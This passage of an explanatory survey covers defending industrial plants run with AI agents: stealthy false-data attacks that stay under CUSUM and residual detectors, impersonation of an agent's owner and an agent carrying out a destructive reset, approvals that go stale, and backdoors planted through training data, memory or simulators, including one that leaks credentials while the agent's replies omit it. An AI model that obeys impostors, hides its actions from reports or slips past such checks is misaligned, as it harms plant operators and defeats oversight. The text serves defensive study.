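A cumulative test deals with this by allowing for a little drift. Each second, it predicts the next reading from the last one and takes the size of the residual, |*r*|. It subtracts an allowance *δ* and adds the result to a running total *S*, which can't fall below zero:

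$$S_{k+1} = \max(0,\; S_k + |r_k| - \delta)$$

An alarm sounds when *S* exceeds a threshold. This is called a CUSUM (cumulative sum) test. Suppose the allowance is 0.0003 m and the threshold is 0.05 m, ignoring the noise a real sensor would add. With the frozen reading, each residual is 0.002 m, so *S* grows by 0.0017 m per second and the alarm sounds after about 30 seconds. This is nearly as fast as the simple balance, and the meters' ordinary errors no longer trigger the alarm.

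However, a falsified reading can also stay within the allowance. If the reading falls behind the true level by 0.0002 m per second, the total stays at zero and no alarm sounds. At that rate, hiding a 1.5 m rise takes 7,500 seconds, or about two hours, compared with 750 seconds for a frozen reading without any check.

The test is still useful because it limits how fast a hidden error can grow. After *t* seconds, the error is at most the threshold plus *δt*. After 750 seconds that is 0.275 m, well below the 1.5 m between the normal level and the trip. Two hours is also long enough for other checks to work. A second level sensor that nobody has tampered with would differ from the first by 0.05 m after 250 seconds, and an operator who measured the tank by hand after an hour would find a 0.72 m gap.

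Urbina and colleagues tested this on a real tank, which would spill if a falsified reading understated its level by more than 0.3 m. They assumed an attacker who knew the detector and stayed below its threshold. Because such an attack is never detected, they measured how much harm it could do and how often the detector raised a false alarm. A test that judged each reading separately needed a very low threshold to prevent a spill, which caused many false alarms. The cumulative test prevented a spill with one false alarm every 170 minutes on average.

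They considered that rate tolerable. It may be tolerable for one tank, but a site with a hundred similar tanks would have a false alarm every 1.7 minutes. The estimate also comes from only eight hours of normal operation, so it is based on about three false alarms.

A physical check depends on the accuracy of its model. Another part of the testbed uses acid dosing to control the water's acidity, which is harder to predict than its level. With the best model the researchers tried, an attacker who stayed undetected needed more than five minutes to reach a damaging acidity, compared with less than three minutes with the two weaker models. None of the models could prevent this indefinitely.

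### Errors that no consistency check can find

Some falsifications leave no residual at all, however sensitive the test. Liu and colleagues proved this for the power grid, where control centres estimate the state of the network from many meters. They use the model

$$z = Hx + e$$

where *x* holds the *n* unknown quantities, *z* the *m* measurements and *e* the ordinary measurement errors. The matrix *H* describes how each measurement depends on the unknowns. The control centre computes the estimate that fits the measurements best, with a weight matrix *W* that gives more influence to more accurate meters:

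$$\hat{x} = (H^TWH)^{-1}H^TWz$$

It then calculates the residual *z* − *Hx̂* and raises an alarm if its overall size exceeds a threshold.

Now suppose someone adds an error *a* to the measurements, and *a* = *Hc* for some vector *c*. The theorem states that the residual does not change. To prove it, put the altered measurements into the formula for the estimate:

$$\hat{x}_a = (H^TWH)^{-1}H^TW(z + Hc) = \hat{x} + c$$

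The new residual is therefore

$$z + Hc - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x}$$

which is the old one. If the original measurements passed the test, the altered ones pass too, while the estimate is wrong by *c*. The altered readings are what the meters would have shown if the true state had been *x* + *c*. They agree with one another perfectly, and agreement is all that the test measures.

The same is true of two equally accurate level sensors on the tank. The only unknown is the level, so *H* is a column of two ones, and the best estimate is the average of the readings. The true level is 3.5 m in each row below.

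| Case | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Estimate | Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both readings correct | 3.5 m | 3.5 m | 3.5 m | 0 and 0 |
| Both lowered by 0.5 m | 3.0 m | 3.0 m | 3.0 m | 0 and 0 |
| Only sensor 1 lowered | 3.0 m | 3.5 m | 3.25 m | −0.25 m and +0.25 m |

Equal errors across the sensors have the form *Hc*, with *c* = −0.5, so the test can't detect them. It does detect an error in only one sensor, because that error doesn't have this form.

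Liu and colleagues also proved that someone who controls more than *m* − *n* meters can always find an error of this kind. With two sensors and one unknown, that means controlling both sensors. Extra sensors raise the number an outsider has to control, provided the sensors are hard to reach from the same place.

The same algebra suggests a defence, which is to protect enough meters from the outsider that those meters alone can determine the state. A hidden error would have to be zero on all of them, which is possible only if *c* is zero, so no hidden error exists. For the tank, one trustworthy measurement is enough. If the flow balance puts the level at 3.5 m while both sensors read 3.0 m, the residual test detects the disagreement and raises an alarm. A majority vote would accept the two false readings and discard the correct value.

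The theorem assumes an attacker who knows *H* and can alter the right meters. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that both are difficult. The configuration of a power grid changes often, and many meters stand behind locked gates. An experienced operator might also notice something odd. The proof uses a simplified, linear model of the grid. In *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, however, Xiao and Weng (2026) extended the argument to the nonlinear equations of alternating current and found that physically consistent false values can still pass residual tests.

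### Detection results from water-treatment testbeds

Most falsified readings are less perfect than this, and researchers have built many detectors to find them. They usually test these detectors on recordings from two small working plants, Secure Water Treatment (SWaT) and Water Distribution (WADI), whose operators staged attacks on them.

*ISTGPT* (Zhang, Xi and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 detectors on both. Its own detector, IstGPT, uses a language model to work out from documents, diagrams and data which sensors and actuators affect each other. A neural network then learns what normal operation looks like. In the table, recall is the share of attack time that a detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged time that falls within an attack.

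| Detector | SWaT precision | SWaT recall | WADI precision | WADI recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IstGPT | 97.7% | 92.6% | 94.5% | 82.8% |
| GTA | 94.8% | 89.4% | 88.4% | 84.0% |
| GeCo | 94.8% | 79.0% | 92.6% | 32.1% |
| MSCRED | 95.5% | 52.4% | 4.9% | 96.2% |

The best results are impressive, but a good result on one testbed is weak evidence of how a detector will perform on the other. GeCo, which derives its rules from normal operation, missed two thirds of the attack time on WADI. MSCRED caught nearly all of it, but about 19 of every 20 moments it flagged were normal. Detectors based on physical models can also perform much better on one testbed than on the other. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reports F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 0.832 on SWaT and 0.615 on WADI.

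High precision on a testbed also depends on how common the attacks are. About 30 per cent of the SWaT test data consists of attacks. The figures for IstGPT imply that it flagged a little under 1 per cent of normal moments. At a plant with the same error rates but only one hour of attack in a year, precision would fall from 97.7 per cent to about 1 per cent, because there would be much more normal time in which false alarms could occur. Zhang and colleagues also chose the alarm threshold that gave the best F1 score, which requires examples of attacks, and few plants have them.

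A plant would more likely set the threshold from its own normal data. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) show in *Where Does Detection Fail?* that this can work badly. For each of five detectors, they scored how unusual the readings were and set a threshold that only 1 per cent of the normal training data exceeded. In later normal operation on SWaT, the scores from four of the detectors exceeded their thresholds between 78 and 80 per cent of the time, evidently because the plant's normal behaviour had moved away from the training data. Only GeCo stayed close to the target, at 1.3 per cent.

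Shi and colleagues found that continually updating a detector's model of normal readings helped in some cases and hurt in others, partly because a long attack can itself become part of what counts as normal. They measured success by the chance that a moment under attack looks more unusual than a normal one. Averaged over five detectors and three testbeds, this was 0.751 without updates and 0.759 with constant updates. It rose to 0.809 when they updated only the detectors whose readings had looked unusual for most of the recording. But they chose those detectors after the recording was complete, which a plant can't do while it is running.

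Detectors built on explicit rules may be less prone to false alarms. The two detectors from the hackfest used invariants, and the researchers saw no false alarms from them during normal operation of SWaT. They cautioned that this depends on the rules covering every aspect of the process's behavior, which is hard to achieve even for a testbed and much harder for a refinery.

### When the controller and the records disagree

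An AI agent is likely to get its readings from the historian, while the PLC uses values directly from the sensors or from other controllers. An outsider may be able to falsify one set of values without the other. The PLC might act on a false level while the historian keeps recording a normal one, so the agent and the operator would both wrongly believe the level was normal.

Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Process Variables from Industrial Network Traffic via Search-Based Optimization*, tested a way to expose false sensor readings. On SWaT, more than 95 per cent of the messages that carry process values travel at the controller level, where the historian does not capture them. Their software passively monitors this traffic and works out which bytes hold which measurement. A detector can then check whether the controllers' values match the historian's.

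In the results below, the PLC received a falsified level reading while the historian recorded normal-looking values. PASAD and GeCo are existing detectors.

| Detector and evidence | F1 score | Time to first alarm |
|---|---|---|
| PASAD, historian only | 0.15 | 187 s |
| PASAD, with controller values | 0.93 | 4 s |
| PASAD, with both views compared | 0.99 | 6 s |
| GeCo, historian only | 0.78 | 39 s |
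| GeCo, with controller values | 0.88 | 2 s |
| GeCo, with both views compared | 1.00 | 2 s |

Most of the speed gain came from having the controllers' values. The comparison then removed most of the remaining errors. At the tank, an alarm after 6 seconds instead of 187 would give the operator three more minutes to act.

These scores are probably higher than a plant could expect. Sheng and colleagues had no recordings of real attacks with both kinds of data, so they inserted attack values into half an hour of normal operation, 20 times for each type of attack. The method also needs unencrypted traffic, so a plant that encrypts its messages would have to get the controllers' values another way. It can't detect tampering with the sensor itself, because the PLC and the historian would then hold the same false number, like the two level sensors that someone lowered by the same amount.

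### What laboratory data cannot show about plants

Blakely made one of the few direct comparisons between a simulator and a real facility. He applied the same kinds of disturbance to data from a simulated chemical process and from a working facility that circulates liquid sodium, and he set the detectors to flag no more than 0.1 per cent of normal readings. On the simulator, established statistical methods detected six of seven disturbances every time. On the real facility, detection rates fell by amounts that varied with the detector and disturbance, and neural networks did worst. The detectors' ranking was somewhat similar in both settings. A simulator may therefore help an engineer choose a detector, but the operator can't use it to predict how many attacks that detector will miss in a real facility.

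Even this comparison used synthetic disturbances, which Blakely added to recorded data. He did not show that each was physically possible, and he assumed an attacker who doesn't adapt to the detector. Urbina and colleagues explain why a perfect experiment is hard to arrange. Data from a working plant gives the most reliable count of false alarms, but researchers can't attack the plant. A simulation allows any attack, but its false alarms are unrealistic. A testbed is a compromise between the two, though the researchers still ruled out some attacks that would have wrecked the pumps by switching them on and off rapidly.

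Lamberts and colleagues reviewed 609 papers published up to 2021 and found that the average paper tested its detector on only 1.3 datasets. Plant operators rarely share data, so researchers reuse the same few testbeds. A recording that lasts days or weeks captures few of the changes a plant goes through over years, such as pump wear, sensor replacements, new products and cold winters.

None of these experiments had an AI agent running the process. An agent may adjust setpoints far more often than a human crew, and in combinations the crew never used, so a detector trained on the crew's habits might flag the agent's ordinary work as an attack. Retraining the detector on data from the agent's first months would reduce the false alarms, but if the agent was already acting on false readings, the detector would learn to accept those too.

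## Unverified operator instructions and commands that have gone out of date

A level reading can be checked against the measured flows, but physical measurements can't confirm that an operator really asked for an inflow of 0.06 cubic metres per second. Before an agent acts on an instruction, separate checks need to establish who sent it, whether that person may order this action in the plant's present state, and whether the instruction still applies.

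Suppose a second outlet pump has raised the tank's outflow to 0.06, and at noon the agent receives a message in the operator's name asking it to raise the inflow to match. An impostor who knew the second pump was about to stop may have written the message. The operator may have written it without noticing that the second pump had just stopped, although the plant's rules forbid an inflow of 0.06 with one pump running. Or the message may have been genuine and correct at noon, but the pump stopped at one o'clock. Verifying the sender helps only against the impostor, yet in all three cases the tank ends up with an inflow of 0.06 and an outflow of only 0.04, and its level reaches the trip point in 750 seconds.

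### Chat messages, shift notes and relayed requests

The name on a chat message is weak evidence of who sent it. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers probed a group of language-model agents for two weeks. One researcher adopted the display name of an agent's owner. In a channel where the agent had already dealt with this researcher, it detected that the account's permanent ID had not changed and refused to comply. In a new private chat, without that history, it accepted the name as proof of ownership and obeyed orders reserved for the owner. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent ID in the agent's standing instructions. A plant would do better to compare IDs in conventional software before the message reaches the agent.

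Asking the sender to confirm doesn't help if the answer comes through the same chat. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) recounts another case from that study, in which an agent asked for confirmation before a destructive reset. Both confirmations came from the unauthorised person who had requested the reset.

A shift note may well be genuine, but it seldom has an expiry time. If an agent reads in a note that the second pump is on, it still has to check that the pump is running now.

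When one agent relays a request to another, the receiving agent may not be able to tell who made it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from four other countries, gives an example from office computing. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks an update agent to install a security patch and clear the firewall logs, and the agent, acting as a confused deputy, does both. If a maintenance agent passes on a contractor's request for more inflow at the tank, it should include the contractor's signed request so that the receiving software can check the contractor's permission.

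Power-grid operators follow strict procedures for spoken orders. FERC's *Communications Reliability Standards*, a 2015 rule from the US energy regulator, requires predefined protocols and "three-part communications". *B Communications*, a staff guide from the utility Snohomish PUD, explains that the sender gives the instruction, the receiver repeats it, and the sender confirms that the repetition is correct. This catches misheard numbers but not impostors, who can also confirm a repetition. An agent could still easily adopt the procedure. If it replied "inflow 0.06 until 14:00, provided both outlet pumps are running", the operator could correct a wrong assumption before it affected the process.

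### Four checks on the person giving the order

The first step is to give each operator a personal account instead of a login that the whole control room shares. Software outside the agent should then attach the verified account to every instruction. An emergency stop should still work without a login.

Role-based permissions then determine what each account may order. *Securing AI Agents* (Ganie, 2025) proposes them for industrial agents, with a two-step login. After the user enters a password and a one-time code, the software looks up the user's role and checks every later request against that role's permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate also warns against checking permissions only at startup, because an old "allow" decision can stay in effect after the permission has ended.

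Permissions based on an operator's role don't change with the state of the plant. An operator whose role covers inflows up to 0.06 has that permission whether one outlet pump is running or two. To account for the plant's present state, the rule needs a condition on it, such as allowing an inflow above 0.04 only while both pumps are running.

The plant can confirm an instruction by contacting the operator through a second channel, such as a phone or a dedicated panel. According to Kodathala and colleagues, this works only if a compromised agent cannot produce the approval and the approval covers exactly the action that follows. European rules for online payments similarly tie the approval code to the amount and the payee. Kodathala and colleagues built a separate gateway that writes the approval request from the actual command instead of the agent's description of it. The user's phone signs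 the request, and the gateway carries out only the command it has stored.

They tested this with 15 language models as approvers. The models caught 30 per cent of harmful requests when they read the agent's description and 98 per cent when they read the gateway's version. They also refused 16 per cent of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. No people took part, so the figures don't measure how well an operator would do. Using a phone had no measurable benefit over showing the confirmation in trusted software on the agent's own machine, so an accurate description of the action seems to matter more than a second device. The phone would still matter if someone took over that machine.

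Two-person approval requires two people to accept an action, each from a personal account. Not all control software supports it. WinCC OA's *IEC 62443 FR*, which compares that control-room product with an industrial security standard, marks dual approval as "Fail", so a plant using the product would have to add the function elsewhere.

| Check | Impostor | Compromised account | Authorised person who is mistaken |
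|---|---|---|---|
| Individual identity | Stops an impostor who has only the operator's name | No protection | No protection |
| Role-based permission | Works only if the identity is verified | Limits the intruder to that account's role | Stops only orders outside the role |
| Second-channel confirmation | The real operator receives the request and can refuse | Works unless the intruder also controls the second channel | May catch a slip, but not a wrong belief |
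| Two-person approval | A second person can refuse | The intruder needs a second account or a careless colleague | A second person may notice the mistake |

A mistaken operator is the hardest case, because they are who they claim to be and pass every identity check. A colleague's approval helps only if the colleague checks the plant independently. If both people rely on a screen where the level has frozen at 3.0 m, both will probably approve the instruction. Replacing the colleague with another agent may add less protection than it seems to, since two agents that run the same model and read the same records can easily make the same mistake.

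Two-person approval also takes time. The tank's operator has 500 seconds between the alarm and the trip, and shouldn't spend them looking for a colleague. It makes sense to require two people to raise the inflow but only one to cut it. The choice is harder for processes where no direction of change is always safe.

### When a correct approval expires

The plant keeps changing while people and software check an instruction. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) describes this problem for language-model agents. An agent reads the state of its surroundings in one step and acts in the next, assuming that nothing has changed in between. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error.

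An approval can become wrong without an attacker, because the system changes after the approval is given. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, measured how often this happens in five simulated systems that adjust themselves, including a sensor network and a job scheduler. They applied a fixed rule to each proposed action, then applied it to the same action again using the system's state eight simulator steps later. Between 3.4 and 24.7 per cent of the approvals that were correct at first had become wrong, depending on the system. A step lasts a different length of time in each simulator, so the rates can't be converted into minutes at a plant.

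Shraga and colleagues also tried giving each approval a limited lifetime, which they estimate roughly as follows:

$$\text{lifetime} \approx \frac{\text{distance to the limit}}{\text{recent change per step}}$$

If the tank's level is 3.0 m, the limit is 3.5 m and the level has been changing by 0.002 m per second, an approval would last 250 seconds. Setting lifetimes this way cut the share of expired approvals to between 0 and 1.8 per cent, although some of the gain may come from blocking more actions. The estimate fails when conditions change abruptly. For example, an approval for a tank with a steady level would get the longest lifetime the software allows, even if the outlet pump stopped a second later.

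### The conveyor that should not restart

*Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues, 2026) examines which part of a control system should make the last check on a command. In its example, people work alongside a robot at an assembly station. The conveyor has stopped while the station waits, and an agent built on a language model decides to restart it. The decision takes about a second, and the command may then wait for an operator's confirmation. Meanwhile, an operator pauses the line to clear a jam. When the old command arrives, it is well formed and comes from a legitimate source, but it could start the machinery while someone is reaching into it.

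In one design, each command carries the time of the decision, a maximum age and the conditions it depends on, such as "the line is in run mode". Software rechecks these just before releasing the command, but it can check only the conditions someone has stated. When a restart command omitted the line's state, the software released it after every pause. A rule from the plant's staff, which the agent could not remove, added the missing condition and blocked all such commands.

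The last check can use a copy of the plant's state. The controller reports each change to a central store, and the software consults the store before it releases the command. The copy is always slightly behind, and the command takes a little more time to reach the controller, so a pause can occur after the state was reported but before the command arrives.

The controller, a PLC, can instead confirm that the line is in run mode and start the conveyor in the same scan, or program cycle. This leaves no gap between the check and the start, because the PLC is also the device that records the pause. Engineers already use such interlocks widely.

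D'Agati and colleagues added a version-conditional command. The controller keeps a number that increases whenever the line's state changes, and the command is valid only while that number matches the one on which the decision was based. A command based on number 41, for example, is invalid once the number rises.

| When the command arrives | Line | Version | Interlock in the controller | Command valid only for version 41 |
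|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pause | Run mode | 41 | Restarts | Restarts |
| During the pause | Paused | 42 | Refuses | Refuses |
| After the operator has ended the pause | Run mode | 43 | Restarts | Refuses |

The difference is in the last row, where the line is back in run mode, so the interlock detects no fault. But someone may have moved a part or left a tool in the machine during the pause, and the agent's decision didn't account for that.

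### What the trials found

In the main trials, D'Agati and colleagues submitted a restart command and paused the line up to 200 milliseconds later. In a second set, they also ended the pause shortly afterwards.

| Last check | Restarts on a paused line | Restarts after the pause had ended |
|---|---|---|
| On a copy of the state | 567 of 1,100 | 277 of 1,000 |
| Interlock in the controller | 0 of 1,100 | 285 of 1,000 |
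| Version-conditional command | 0 of 1,100 | 0 of 1,000 |

The controllers still carried out every valid command in these trials. The check on the copy failed about half the time, but that rate depends on when the researchers chose to pause the line, so the length of the unprotected interval is more informative. With all components on one server and a small simulated network delay, the check missed at least half of the pauses made 6 to 16 milliseconds after submission. On a local Wi-Fi network, this range was 20 to 40 milliseconds. Over a wide-area link, it began at 160 milliseconds and continued to 200, the longest delay the researchers tried.

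An operator will rarely press pause within such a short interval. Commands wait far longer for a model or a person, and any recheck at release, even on a copy, covers most of that wait. D'Agati and colleagues analysed the records of a job shop, a factory that makes many different products in small batches. The machine had changed state for 5 to 43 per cent of decisions that waited an hour, depending on how the plant scheduled its work. Within a minute the figure was usually below 1 per cent, but it reached 14 per cent for decisions made the moment a machine became idle. These rates come from one factory and can't be applied to others, but the results suggest that a plant should start with a recheck at release and reserve checks in the controller for actions that could hurt someone within a fraction of a second.

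Version numbers can also block valid commands. In one experiment, the controller held three rapidly changing values besides the line's state. When every change increased the version number, between 37 and 100 per cent of valid commands failed, depending on how fast the values changed. When only changes in the line's state increased it, the controller refused none of 800. At the tank, a version number that increased with every new level reading would block almost all of the agent's commands, while one that increased only when the pumps or operator holds changed would rarely block a valid command.

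Stop commands need the opposite treatment, since obeying an outdated stop is usually safer than refusing a stop. The software releases an ordinary stop without checking its age or conditions, and emergency stops bypass the software. A stop also cancels earlier commands for the same equipment. Without that rule, 238 of 330 restart commands went out after a stop that should have prevented them, compared with none when the rule was applied.

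### How far the results extend to a real plant

The researchers used six hardware arrangements, ranging from a single server to separate machines on local and wide-area networks and small ARM and RISC-V boards. They also ran the controller tests on OpenPLC, a software PLC. In the OpenPLC tests, about one in six commands checked only on a copy acted on a paused line. With either check in the controller, none of 180 commands did. All the controllers were software without physical inputs or outputs, so no conveyor moved. The researchers ran only the main trials as five independent campaigns, and ran most of the others once.

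D'Agati and colleagues state that the zeros for the controller checks follow from the design. A controller that compares version numbers correctly can't accept an old one. The trials confirm that the mechanism worked as intended, and the new evidence is the measured intervals and the number of commands lost to blocking. The prototype doesn't verify who sent a command or certify physical safety, which remains the job of the safety systems.

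The guarantee also covers only the state that the controller holds. If the tank's second outlet pump has its own PLC, the inlet's PLC has only a copy of the pump's status, which can be briefly out of date. This delay hardly matters for this tank, because the level rises by only 0.4 millimetres in 200 milliseconds. The noon instruction is a much bigger risk because it could stay in force for hours. If it carried an expiry time and the condition "while both outlet pumps are running", ordinary software could cancel it when the second pump stopped.

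## Poisoned training data, documents and memory

Poisoned data can do harm for months because it stays in storage and can affect decisions long after the intruder has lost access, whereas an instruction with an expiry time stops affecting the tank when the time runs out. A forged maintenance bulletin can mislead the agent only once if the agent reads it and discards it. But if someone files the bulletin in the maintenance library, the agent will find it again whenever it looks up the outlet pump, and changing every password on the site won't remove it.

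Poisoned training data may teach a model a single false fact, such as a pump capacity of 0.06 cubic metres per second instead of 0.04, or make it slightly worse at everything. Researchers have paid most attention to backdoors. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular cue, called the trigger, appears in its input, and then does what the attacker chose. Ordinary tests miss a backdoor unless they include the trigger.

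### Where poisoned data is stored

| Store | Who can write to it | How an alteration reaches the tank | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Web authors, data suppliers and the model's publisher; for a plant's own models, anyone who can change the historian | The model learns a wrong pattern and requests a wrong inflow | A fixed set of tests, repeated after every retraining |
| Retrieved documents | Manufacturers and anyone with editing rights to the library | The agent looks up a false pump capacity | The manufacturer's original, or the measured flow |
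| Agent memory | The agent, and indirectly anyone whose text it reads | The agent recalls a false note about the second outlet pump | A record of where each note came from |
| Simulator or process model | Its developer and the engineers who configure it | A dangerous inflow looks safe in the simulation | Replaying measurements from the real tank |

Memory is unusual because the agent writes it itself. If an agent reads a forged work order and saves the note "both outlet pumps always run", it may rely on that note weeks later, with no sign that the claim came from an outsider. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes this route, in which an agent receives corrupted inputs through its tools and saves them during normal work. Earlier research mostly assumed that the attacker had direct access to the agent or its memory.

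*MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents without defences. Poisoned memories shifted 55 to 67 per cent of their responses towards the attacker's target, although the same agents completed 91 to 97 per cent of tasks correctly with clean memories. Software that cleans the memory cut the share of shifted responses to 27 per cent overall, but only to 37 per cent for the most difficult class of attack. Poisoned memories are hard to remove partly because several notes can each look plausible and mislead the agent only in combination.

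Rates like these depend heavily on the set-up. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) points out that an earlier attack placed its notes in memory more than 95 per cent of the time, but under largely idealised conditions. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that filters for prompt injection only partly cover memory poisoning.

A poisoned simulator can mislead an agent that uses it to test decisions before acting. Suppose someone changes the tank's floor area in the simulator from 10 to 20 square metres. With an inflow of 0.06 cubic metres per second and an outflow of 0.04, the simulated level rises by 0.001 m per second, from 3 m to 4.2 m in twenty minutes, and stays below the trip at 4.5 m. The real level rises twice as fast and reaches the trip in twelve and a half minutes. Replaying one recorded filling of the real tank in the simulator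 would expose the error.

Backdoors in a simulator are harder to find. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained controllers in simulators they had secretly altered. In three simulated movement tasks and two robot tasks, the controllers took the attacker's chosen action 92 to 99 per cent of the time when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, they performed nearly as well as controllers from a clean simulator. The behaviour carried over to two physical robots, one of which drove into another robot that it normally avoided.

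Rathbun and colleagues recommend simulators whose code engineers can inspect, but concede that inspection can miss things. Comparison with a second simulator from another supplier would reveal wrong physics, such as the doubled floor area, but not a backdoor whose trigger the second simulator never produces. According to *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026), most experiments on poisoned controllers use video games or simplified control tasks. The robot experiments are closer to industrial conditions, but still very different from running a gas plant.

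### How much poison a language model needs

Researchers used to measure poisoned data as a share of the training data, which made large models look safer. A larger model trains on more text, so an attacker would have to plant more poisoned text to reach the same share.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. Those 250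 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's standard training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's.

The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples an attacker needed.

Producing gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach a model, and Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes effects. In a related test, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether backdoors planted during pretraining survive the later training that turns the model into an assistant.

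In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1 per cent of the training text for three models, then used only clean data to train each model as an agent that runs commands on a computer. The trigger was an ordinary-looking file path in the user's request. Given 32 attempts at each request, the agent with 0.6 billion parameters ran the attacker's command at least once for 13 per cent of requests, compared with 52 per cent for the 1.7-billion-parameter agent and 93 per cent for the 4-billion-parameter agent. On ordinary tasks, the poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones.

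That strong effect took roughly half a million poisoned documents. With 2,500 documents and a different trigger that was much weaker to begin with, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the command for only 1.4 per cent of requests, and that figure comes from a single training run.

Fine-tuning takes far fewer examples. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter agent 161 times with different mixtures of clean and poisoned conversations. The poisoned conversations taught it to add a hidden tool call that sent the user's credentials to an outsider. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered rather than their share. The agent never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half the data, but it commonly did from about 1,000.

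The evidence on model size is mixed. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) taught models to favour one company over a rival. After fine-tuning on clean data, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 per cent of the bias, but one with 709 million kept less than 15 per cent. A mild preference may be easier to train away than a fixed response to a trigger.

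Graf and colleagues also estimated how much planted text reaches a training set. They found comment sections on 3.4 per cent of web pages. In their simulation, text extraction kept 71.9 per cent of planted comments, and 5.5 per cent of those then passed the quality filters:

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.13\%$$

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data. That is a lot of work for a person but feasible for automated software.

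The share of poison does matter for a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse models became at predicting clean text. The relative loss Δ grew with the poisoned share *ε* approximately as

$$\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^a$$

where *C* and *a* depend on the model's size and on how long it has trained. Larger models were more sensitive. These experiments used larger shares of poison than the work on backdoors does.

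### What carries over to a plant

Clean data doesn't dilute a backdoor, so a company that fine-tunes an agent on 100,000 of its own work orders can't assume that a thousand bad ones will have no effect. The thresholds from these experiments can't be applied directly to a plant, because they ranged from 250 documents to many thousands depending on the behaviour, and none of the experiments taught a model to change a setpoint. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) reports reliable backdoors from only a few poisoned records of agents at work, so a plant can't assume that fewer than 750 are harmless.

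*Malice in Agentland* also shows how a one-off attack can become permanent. Developers often record a powerful agent carrying out tasks and train a cheaper model on the recordings. If a web page hijacks the agent, the cheaper model learns the bad action from the recording. A plant that trains a small model on its main agent's logs should therefore remove, or at least have someone review, any session in which the agent read unverified text.

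Plant operators can't inspect the training data of a model they buy, and benchmark scores won't reveal a backdoor. Checking an agent's actions is more promising. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that examined each tool call before it ran. It caught every malicious call and wrongly flagged 1.73 per cent of legitimate ones, although all the malicious calls were copies of one command. In the main tests, the agent's replies never mentioned the malicious call, so operators need a log of what an agent did as well as its own summary.

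Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, looked for a publicly known incident in which a dormant alteration later caused coordinated destruction by many agents, and found none up to early August 2026. Researchers have demonstrated each step of such an attack separately.

### Poisoned attack detectors

A plant has more control over the detectors it trains on its own records, and the experiments on these detectors are closer to industry. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) trained 11 detectors on normal data from the SWaT water-treatment testbed. They then added recorded attacks to the training data as if they were normal, in amounts equal to 1 to 10 per cent of it. A plant could do the same by accident if it exported a month of historian data that included an unnoticed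 attack.

| Detector | How it judges a reading | F1 score, clean data | Worst F1 score, contaminated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM-AE | Neural network trained on normal sequences | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| LOF | How crowded its neighbourhood is | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| KNN | Distance to similar past readings | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| PCA | Fit to the main patterns in the data | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| IForest | How easily random splits isolate it | 0.73 | 0.73 |

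Contamination of 1 per cent cut the scores of LOF and KNN by more than half. Both compare a new reading with its closest neighbours in the training data, so one recorded attack can make a similar attack look normal. PCA and IForest summarise the data as a whole, so a few bad records barely affect them.

The test probably exaggerates the difference. Ozbek and colleagues divided most of the data at random, so consecutive seconds of one attack could be split between the training and test sets, which is the worst case for a detector that looks for close neighbours. They also set every alarm threshold with clean, labelled data, which a plant with contaminated records may not have. Still, a detector that scores slightly lower on clean data may be the better choice if nobody can confirm that the records are clean.

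Detectors that retrain themselves while the plant runs give an intruder repeated chances to poison them. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020), the first paper to test this, reported that a neural-network detector resisted poisoning for all ten relevant attacks in the SWaT data. Later that year, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai poisoned a similar detector by feeding it gradually falsified readings from one sensor (*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, 2020). It then accepted each of seven tank-level attacks in at least some configurations.

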